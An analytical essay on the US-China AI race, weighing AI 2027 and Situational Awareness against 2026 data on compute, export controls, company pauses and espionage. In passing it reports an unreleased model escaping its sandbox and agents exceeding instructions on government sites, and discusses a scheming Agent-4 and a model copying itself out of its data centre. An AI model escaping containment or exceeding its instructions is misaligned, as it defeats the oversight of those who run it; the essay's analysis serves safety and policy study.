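Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in the research group Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, report that in cybersecurity the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. The comparison covers one skill and isn't between countries, but Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. GLM 5.3, a later model from the Chinese company Zhipu, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in a test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The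 Epoch Brief*.

A gap of six to seven months is close to the six months that *AI 2027* gives DeepCent in mid-2026, but it fits Aschenbrenner's expectation much less well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, six and a half months of algorithmic progress is equivalent to having a cluster about 2.6 times as large. Even if computing power also grows threefold a year, the whole gap is a factor of about five. Aschenbrenner hoped for a factor of 10 to 100 from algorithms alone, and China is this close despite having far fewer chips. His forecast was conditional on good security, so he could reply that the secrets got out. Chinese companies may also have gained ground by training on the outputs of American models.

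All these comparisons use public models, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The AI Futures Project gives an example in a footnote. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1, a model of similar ability. But OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and had something about as good as R1 well before o1's release. In a race to automate research, the models that count are the ones companies use internally. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2 or the full Agent-3 before the vote, so an outsider comparing public models in the summer of 2027 would badly underestimate its lead.

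The real American companies also have no obvious leader like OpenBrain. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch's index of overall capability, and Mantell and Stewart described Google's Gemini as closer to the front than at any time since February. A few weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, eight points above the previous Fable. If the United States is six months ahead of China but its leading companies are only weeks apart, none of them can slow down for six months without being overtaken by another American company.

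### Chips, smuggling and export controls

The compute shares in *AI 2027* have held up well. The AI Futures Project expected China to have 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and American companies to have 70% in mid-2027. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's AI compute has ended up in China since 2022, and 72% in the United States. The two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Epoch sorts chips by location and the forecast sorts them by user. For example, a data centre in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company doesn't add to China's share in Epoch's figures.

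A country's share of the world's AI chips can change quickly because most of the chips are new. Additions to computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to the same newsletter. If that growth continues and old chips stay in use, chips installed in the past twelve months make up about 60% of the total. A country that held 10% of the chips and then received none for a year would be down to 4%. A year of loose controls would raise its share just as fast. A compute advantage therefore depends on controls that hold every year, and decisions made in 2024 have little effect on the balance in 2027.

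In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved customers in China, whereas in the scenario the White House only tightens its chip controls. The H200 is much stronger than the H20, which the AI Futures Project had in mind when it counted China's legal imports. If Washington let China buy better chips, the 10% share and DeepCent's multiplier would both be too low.

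The amount of smuggling in the scenario is also realistic. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. The scenario has smugglers bringing in 60,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips by mid-2026, which would also cost $3 billion at a plausible price of $50,000 each. The exact match is partly luck, since Malaysia is only one route and the real shipments may have contained older chips with less computing power for the money.

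Export controls work partly because China can't easily replace what it loses. Stewart also reports research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. The United States is vulnerable in Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips in *AI 2027*, which is why Chinese hawks in the story talk about a blockade or an invasion. Huawei's factories matter most in the long run because they provide more than half of the growth in China's compute in the scenario, and their chips don't cross a border where the United States could stop them.

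### How much a chip advantage is worth

More than half a year before the vote in *AI 2027* would take place, Anthropic published figures that make training compute look much less important than it does in the scenario. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November that companies limit AI progress using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own loss curve. He also reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He wrote that capabilities have grown in recent years mainly because of algorithmic progress.

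OpenBrain uses 10^27 operations to train Agent-0 in late 2025, and is building data centres that could train a model with 10^28. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, finishing a run of 10^28 operations in 100 days would take roughly 2.9 million H100s, almost all the chips China has in the scenario in mid-2026. A run of 10^26 would take about 29,000, or 1% of China's chips. If a frontier model needs only 10^26 operations, China has enough chips to train one many times over, and the American lead has to come from something other than the number of chips available for training.

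Anthropic said that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the figure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a Chinese company without Anthropic's methods would need a larger training run to get the same model.

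Other figures in Kaplan's paper show how much of the progress comes after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 12 points lower. The difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Comparing American and Chinese models by pretraining loss alone could therefore misidentify which country is ahead.

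Algorithmic progress on this scale makes a chip advantage expire sooner. Suppose the United States has seven times as much compute as China, both know the same algorithms, and each puts all its chips into one training run. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, China can train today's American model in about 13 months without buying more chips. At Aschenbrenner's slower rate, it would take about 20 months. If AI then made algorithmic research ten times faster, the 13 months would shrink to under six weeks. China would still be behind, because the Americans would have improved their models too. But a chip advantage is unlikely to keep a dangerous capability out of China's hands for years.

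This calculation assumes that China gets the new algorithms and that they work as well on small training runs as on large ones. Many algorithms help large runs more. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times more efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times more efficient. A country with fewer chips gets less out of such a discovery even if it learns every detail. Davidson asks whether this would prevent an intelligence explosion and concludes that the effect is probably small, given how companies seem to measure their progress. The effect should also be small for China if 10^26 operations are enough, since China can carry out runs of that size.

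Much of what is called algorithmic progress also comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the published methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 on the public datasets of each year. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year, much less than the sixfold of Ho and colleagues. The experiments used no more than 10^19 operations, which is tiny, and left out reinforcement learning and everything companies keep secret, so they can't show how fast the frontier moves. If data matters this much at the frontier as well, part of the American lead consists of datasets, and Chinese companies could build their own without access to the best chips.

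Chips matter more for research than for any single training run. Researchers need them to test ideas, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes about 80% of the company's acceleration to AI itself, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after counting the extra compute that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy as its researchers became more productive. If he is right, a company can't get the full benefit of AI researchers without many more chips, and a chip shortage would hold down DeepCent's multiplier even if DeepCent stole every secret. METR's estimate doesn't test the forecast's 10x and 25x multipliers, because it covers a single American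 company whose research has sped up far less than that.

According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 an hour for each chip, the 100-day run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, so most of the money must go on other things, such as experiments and serving customers. A Chinese company could pay for the training run, but would find it much harder to pay for all the experiments that show what to train.

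## Whether a lead is used for safety

A long lead gives a country time to be careful, but the country may prefer to use that time for something else. Aschenbrenner wants an American lead partly for military reasons. He also argues that a lead is the best protection against losing control of AI, and his argument has five steps:

1. Superintelligence will bring severe safety problems, because people will have to control systems much smarter than themselves and may have only months to learn how.
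2. Solving these problems may require a delay at a critical moment, such as six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion.
3. A leader that is two months ahead has no room for such a delay, whereas a leader that is two years ahead does.
4. A treaty is unlikely to provide the time instead, because cheating would be too tempting.
5. The main hope is therefore a healthy lead for an alliance of democracies.

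The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise that the leader will choose to use its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States would "almost certainly race" if it were two months ahead. But he says only that a country two years ahead could slow down if it had to, not that it would.

The six months in step 2 is a guess. The researchers in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* need three months. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. If he is right, even a two-year lead is too short, and step 3 fails whatever the leader wants to do. The United States doesn't have a two-year lead, since China seems to be closer to six months behind.

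### When the leader is winning

OpenBrain has the same two-month lead in both endings of *AI 2027*, so the length of the lead can't explain why the company slows down in one and continues in the other. In the slowdown ending, the committee gives up the whole lead, which Aschenbrenner thought no country would do in such a tight race. In the other ending, the Americans pull further ahead after the committee votes to continue, and they turn down a Chinese offer to pause because they are winning. A longer lead makes slowing down less risky, but it can also make a country less willing to slow down because victory looks closer.

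A scenario can't prove how real officials would behave, but two historical cases hint that a country with a lead may not slow down. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but it continued after the German effort had failed. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was in fact ahead, so a country can also have a lead without knowing it. Neither case closely matches AI, because nobody was asking the builders of the bomb to stop until they could prevent it from acting on its own.

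A lead also has uses that compete with safety. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of even a few months to bring a large military advantage, so a government that believed him would have to give up some of that advantage to slow down. A company that slowed down would have to give up sales.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman calculated how careful the winner of such a race would be. In their model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

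Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. The second team has no reason to cut its safety this far as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which is true whenever *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*.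 The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e* without being overtaken, or total safety if the gap is larger than the enmity.

This supports Aschenbrenner's third step. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. Doubling the gap to 0.4 reduces that chance to 60%. But halving the enmity has the same effect, and Aschenbrenner says much less about enmity.

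In this calculation, the second team's enmity limits the leader because the second team decides whether to cut corners. If the second team is China, an American lead allows less safety the more the Chinese government fears an American victory. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, that government has good reason to fear one, because American success leads to its overthrow. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's affairs, which should lower the enmity, but he would make the promise only once the United States was clearly going to win. In the model, the enmity has to be low while the race is still going on.

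Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams have more information. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. With a higher *μ*, capability matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners on safety.

| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
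| *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close, gives a team a reason to take risks. But full information, where teams know every team's capability, can be safer than private information, where each team knows only its own. This is true with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1. Both governments in *AI 2027* know roughly how far apart they are, so the full-information case applies to them.

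Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With an enmity of 1, a maximum capability of 1 and full information, it rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, as the American companies do in the slowdown ending. They also suggest building trust between nations, although secrecy about capabilities would make this harder.

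The model can't test whether a leader will use its lead for safety, because it assumes that the leader will. A leader in the model knows exactly how likely a disaster is and wants to avoid one, so it takes every precaution its lead allows. The committee in the race ending has the same reason to avoid a disaster, but it has persuaded itself that one is unlikely. Someone who believes *s* is already close to 1 sees no reason to slow down, however large the lead. The model also has no unit of time, so it can't show whether two months is too short or two years is long enough.

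### What the companies did in 2026

In 2026 real companies had to decide whether to slow down, and they slowed to a limited extent. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September, for the second time in three months. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, it did so hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again. Lawmakers and technology experts were pressing AI companies to slow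 down and build guardrails to stop agents from acting on their own.

Anthropic's delay is closer to what Aschenbrenner had in mind, because no accident forced it. The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, and perhaps half of a lead over another American company.

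These decisions count against the bleakest reading of *AI 2027*, in which competition always overrides safety. But OpenAI's pauses followed embarrassing incidents, and both companies still want others to slow down with them. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

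RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explains why a company that takes the danger seriously might still refuse to stop alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stops and the rival doesn't, the world is worse off. But OpenAI can make the same calculation with the names reversed, and at least one of the two companies must be wrong. If each company trusts itself more than the others, each will conclude that it should keep going.

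RogerDearnaley also suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI are less worried about China than before. The companies have made it harder for Chinese developers to train on the outputs of American models, and he thinks those developers are starting to fall behind as a result. If he is right about the motive, a longer lead did make the leading companies more willing to slow down, as Aschenbrenner's argument requires. But this is an outsider's reading, and Amodei's stated reason was to hold Anthropic to a higher standard of safety.

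In his September essay, Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. American companies could keep their positions relative to one another if they all slowed by the same amount, but the United States would keep its lead over China only if China slowed down too or export controls held it back. Otherwise, a year of American caution would use up a lead of 6 to 12 months.

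### Why six weeks may buy only two or three days

The AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's delay and found that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland adds that the model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The estimate is small because the delay holds up only one pretraining run. Anthropic's researchers continue to run experiments and improve algorithms with help from existing models, and they can apply what they discover to the run when it starts in January.

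The estimate measures how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not how much safer the next model will be. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing the weights, the delay could matter a great deal even if progress hardly slows. The estimate also leaves out any influence on other companies and comes from a simulation whose assumptions about AI research may be wrong.

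Anthropic seems to be giving up much less than six weeks of its lead. If the delay slows its progress by only three days, it loses only three days against a rival that continues as before. Safety work that gives up so little of the lead is welcome, but it is weak evidence that a leader would accept a larger loss. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay set Anthropic back at all, since the company might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

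Anthropic's other promise should have a larger effect. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that improves later models. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the takeoff would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays add up because the wait applies to every new model, but research continues in the meantime with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

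In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds Amodei's offer of 14 days hopelessly small and favors stopping over slowing down. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After seeing the 14-day figure, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50.

Amodei also proposes a law that would initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that 60 days would delay superintelligence by 126 days, about four months. That delay is longer than the alignment work takes in *AI 2027*, but shorter than Aschenbrenner's six months and much shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for. A regulator could lengthen the wait, and Lifland recommends a longer one. So far, Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day version.

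### Whether calling for a lead creates the race

Some of Aschenbrenner's critics think a national campaign for a lead would make the country less willing to use that lead for safety. They draw on securitisation theory, which studies how an issue comes to count as a matter of security. Somebody with authority declares that a threat endangers the group's survival, and if the audience agrees, it accepts measures it would normally reject. For example, nobody expects a country to bomb a neighbour's power station because its air pollution kills ten people a year across the border, but bombing a launch site becomes a serious option if a missile fired from it kills five.

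In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Nathan Sears applied this theory to dangers that face all of humanity, from atomic weapons to climate change. He found that governments tend to fail to address these dangers when the great powers see them mainly as threats from one another. The critics see the same pattern in *Situational Awareness*, where one counted 31 mentions of "national security" and 6 of "humanity".

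The critics question the unstated premise that the United States would use a two-year lead for safety. They argue that to get the lead, the country would have to mobilise around the belief that coming second means destruction, and officials who believed this would find it hard to decide, two years later, that they could safely slow down. The critics also think Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause too quickly. He expects superintelligence to require enormous sums and a huge national effort, and a government that never became so alarmed might never fund that effort, which would leave everyone more time.

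The obvious reply is that the rivalry exists whatever anyone writes. The United States was already restricting chip exports to China before Aschenbrenner published his essay, and American companies would compete with one another even if China had no AI industry. Bauschard disputes the race narrative in *The Race to What?* (2026), but even he grants that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else.

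The reply shows that a rivalry exists, but the critics also worry about how bitter it becomes. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a campaign that doubled both the American lead and the enmity between the two countries would leave the leader exactly as careless as before. It is hard to know how much a single essay adds to that enmity, since governments have plenty of other reasons to distrust each other.

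The events of 2026 suggest that companies will give up some of their lead for safety, but that fear of China limits how much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he writes, authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He announced Anthropic's six-week delay in the same essay.

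## What espionage does to the lead

A country can lose its lead without slowing down if a rival steals what put it ahead. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent stays about six months behind OpenBrain until it steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and by August it is two months behind. The narrow gap that frightens the Oversight Committee in October is therefore largely the result of the theft, so a reader who doubts the theft has reason to doubt that the race would be so close.

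### Weights and secrets

A thief who takes a model's weights gets all of the model's current capabilities, but the stolen copy soon falls behind because the developer keeps building better models.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives progress multipliers for the two companies that show both effects. In December 2026, AI makes research twice as fast at OpenBrain and 1.5 times as fast at DeepCent. By April 2027, two months after the theft, the multipliers are 5 and 4, so DeepCent has almost kept pace. By August they are 25 and 10, and by December, in the race ending, they are 1,000 and 200. Some of the later difference comes from OpenBrain's extra chips and from American cyberattacks, so the widening gap overstates how fast a stolen model loses its value.

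Algorithmic secrets leak more steadily than models do and are much harder to contain. Dean compares a leak of 1 kilobyte a month with the 2 terabytes a month needed to steal a model. (He calls this a difference of about a million times, but by his figures it is two billion.) Around a thousand employees of a leading company know the important secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory.

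A developer that steals a research secret can skip the experiments that led to it, but still has to train a model. In AI 2027, DeepCent learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before the Americans catch China's last spy in OpenBrain. It then has to build its own versions with half of OpenBrain's compute. A country with very few chips would gain little from the same information.

Aschenbrenner also argued in 2024 that AI companies need to protect their secret methods years before they need to protect their weights. He thought they were already discovering the methods they would use to build AGI. Weights, he wrote, become truly valuable only near AGI, so a stolen GPT-4 would do China little good.

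### The security forecast

RAND describes the attackers on its scale by their budgets and staff. SL1 covers amateurs with up to $1,000, and SL2 covers professional hackers with up to $10,000. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and industrial spies with $1 million and about ten experienced people. SL4 covers the ordinary operations of foreign intelligence agencies, with $10 million and a team of about 100. SL5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which might spend $1 billion and use 1,000 people over several years.

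Dean applies the scale separately to weights and secrets. A developer reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding kind of attacker from taking its best model in under two months. To reach the same level for secrets, it must have a 95% chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte (about 170 words) of the most useful 10 kilobytes it discovered in the past month.

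| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain, secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepCent, weights | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepCent, secrets | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenBrain staff who know the main secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, leaking to China | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

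OpenBrain therefore spends almost two years with models worth stealing and no reliable defence against a state that wants them. On these assumptions, one successful theft is a fairly modest guess. Dean polled people at a security workshop in November 2024, and 21 of the 27 who answered agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030, though people who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most.

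The improvement at the end of 2027 is more doubtful. In a second poll, about ten people gave an average chance of 41.5% that Stargate, OpenAI's giant data centre project, or a cluster of similar size would reach SL5 before 2028. Dean adjusted this upwards because the government gets involved so early in the scenario and progress is so fast. He is also inconsistent about when OpenBrain reaches level 5 for secrets, giving December 2027 in his tables and 2028 in his text.

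Dean's estimate of the number of spies is also optimistic. He starts from a rate of 0.5%, roughly that of the Manhattan Project's thousand most important employees, and raises it to 1% in 2026. Respondents in the second poll gave a 51% chance that a group of 200 carefully chosen American researchers would include at least one spy or coerced person. If each researcher carries the same independent risk, that risk is about 0.36%, and a group of 100 would still have a 30% chance of including at least one, whereas Dean estimates that none remain by December.

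### Why China steals only one model

After China steals Agent-2, OpenBrain shuts down most of the fast connections out of its data centres. Agent-3 fills about 10 terabytes, and the AI Futures Project estimates that a similar theft would now take more than three months. China could still mount a much larger operation, but American intelligence agencies are confident they would detect it in advance.

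The narrow gap also makes a second theft less useful. By the scenario's multipliers, DeepCent in August 2027 could reach OpenBrain's current level on its own in two to three and a half months, so a copy that took three months to steal would save it two weeks at best. Some Chinese officials in the story still want to try again, perhaps because a faster theft would help much more.

Both reasons depend on theft being slow, but it may get faster. Dean expects the best model to shrink from 10 terabytes in April to 5 in December as algorithms improve, which would halve the time needed to steal it at the same transfer rate. Models could shrink faster if more of their ability comes from reinforcement learning and less from size. OpenBrain builds only three major models in 2027 before its security reaches level 5, so one more successful theft would give China two of the three.

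### Aschenbrenner's stolen researcher

In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. He thought Google DeepMind might have the best security among them, yet it had rated itself at level 0 on its own scale, where level 4 gives a developer some chance against the most capable states. He also thought the leaks were helping China more than export controls were holding it back, because the controls might triple what Chinese companies pay for compute, while the secrets could be worth a cluster ten or more times as large.

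The theft he fears most is of an AI that can do AI research, just before the intelligence explosion. China could use the stolen AI at once, even if its own research had been far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish". If China then skipped precautions that the Americans were taking, it could reach superintelligence first. The Americans would have to hurry too, and would lose their chance to be careful even if they won.

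*AI 2027* has a milder version of this. Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's research but needs human researchers to manage it, and DeepCent still ends up two months behind, mainly because it has fewer chips. *Situational Awareness* gives less weight to chips, but this difference matters little for safety, because Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two months leaves no room for caution.

He doesn't consider the problem hopeless. Perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough, and trading firms manage to protect methods that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But he thinks that keeping model weights from a determined state would require government help, isolated data centres and intensive vetting of staff. A company might refuse security measures that slowed its research by 10%, because a less careful competitor would overtake it.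 He argues that the country would still be much better off with the slower research if it stayed secret.

Security could slow research by more than 10%. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on LessWrong, predicts that state-proof security would slow both safety and capabilities research "a lot". Over a year, a country six months ahead would lose only about five weeks of its lead to a 10% slowdown, but a 50% slowdown would erase the whole lead. Security therefore shortens the lead it protects, unless the rival has to take similar measures. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent has to take them because it fears American sabotage.

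Some of the security measures against espionage also help contain a misaligned AI, so a government would have a reason to pay for them even if it expected no espionage. Dean gives DeepCent's best model in December 2027 a 10% chance of successfully copying itself out of its data centre. He would have put the chance at 50% if DeepCent had not reached security level 5 for its model weights by then.

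### How theft changes the argument for slowing down

If China never stole Agent-2 and remained six months behind, DeepCent in October 2027 would be where OpenBrain was in April, when AIs made OpenBrain's research five times as fast. By the scenario's multipliers, OpenBrain does about 145 months of ordinary research between April and October. DeepCent would need 29 months to match that at a constant multiplier of 5, or six months if it accelerated exactly as OpenBrain did. It has fewer chips, so it would probably take longer than six months.

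That leaves plenty of time for the slowdown. In January 2028, when OpenBrain has an aligned model about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, DeepCent would have reached only OpenBrain's level of the previous July, so OpenBrain would still be about three months ahead. The committee could no longer argue that slowing down meant handing the lead to China, though it might still decide against slowing down because OpenBrain was winning.

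If China did not steal Agent-2 in February, however, it might steal a later model instead. OpenBrain tightens its security because of the February theft, so without it China might find Agent-4 easier to steal in September. A theft then would erase the lead just before the vote. Chinese leaders in the story consider waiting for a better model for this reason. If they did steal Agent-4, they would also acquire an AI that was scheming against its makers, without the evidence that had alarmed OpenBrain's safety team.

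Repeated theft would be worse for Aschenbrenner's plan. If China could take every new model within weeks, the United States would never lead by more than a few weeks, however fast it worked, and would have no spare time for safety work. Theft might also make the rivalry more hostile, as it does in *AI 2027*. Even without more hostility, cutting the gap to a third cuts the leader's safety level to a third in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race.

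But repeated theft also weakens the case for racing. DeepCent will soon have every improvement OpenBrain makes, so American research advances both sides. If the Americans pause before their models can automate research, a rival that depends on stolen models has nothing new to steal and must rely on its own researchers. Once China has stolen an automated researcher, it can use it to keep advancing during a pause. The best time to stop and fix security is therefore before such a model exists. Aschenbrenner wanted a crash programme to improve security for much the same reason. He warned that if the United States left it too late, it would have to choose between delivering superintelligence to China and waiting while its lead ran out.

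Both texts treat China as the thief and the United States as the victim. Dean gives the Americans up to ten sources inside DeepCent in 2025, but OpenBrain gains nothing important from them. He argues that China is too far behind to make discoveries that would help the leader, which is reasonable until the gap narrows. American spies might have been more useful for finding out whether DeepCent's AI was safe. In the slowdown ending, the Americans badly want to know this in June 2028, but Dean has China remove the last American source in May 2027.

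### What has leaked so far

The best-documented theft is Linwei Ding's, which Aschenbrenner cited in 2024 as probably a small part of a much larger problem. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, while working at Google and secretly dealing with two Chinese companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

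The judge threw out part of Ding's conviction in August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade secret conviction stood, but the evidence did not prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

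The stolen files described Google's chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. They didn't contain a model's weights or the kind of training breakthrough that Aschenbrenner worries about. One employee was able to take a great deal of material from a company with relatively good security, but the case doesn't show that a Chinese company built a better model as a result.

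No theft of a frontier model's weights had become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none has happened, since participants in Dean's second poll gave only a 47% chance that the US government would discover such a theft within a month. It is also consistent with *AI 2027*, where China steals its first model in February 2027.

Developers still seem far from able to stop a determined state. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes AI companies as "a long way from state-proof security". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), whose authors interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former state hackers and executives of leading AI companies, concludes that securing a national project "wouldn't be easy". In *Security*, a FAR.AI talk, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said the group of about 40 people wanted to give American companies the option of security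 level 5 (SL5) within three years. Dean allows OpenBrain about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5, with help from superhuman AIs.

Chinese companies have also found a cheaper way to benefit from American models, called *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often legitimately distill their own models, but American companies forbid competitors to distill theirs. Dean's security levels don't cover distillation, and Aschenbrenner named only weights and algorithmic secrets as the key assets to protect.

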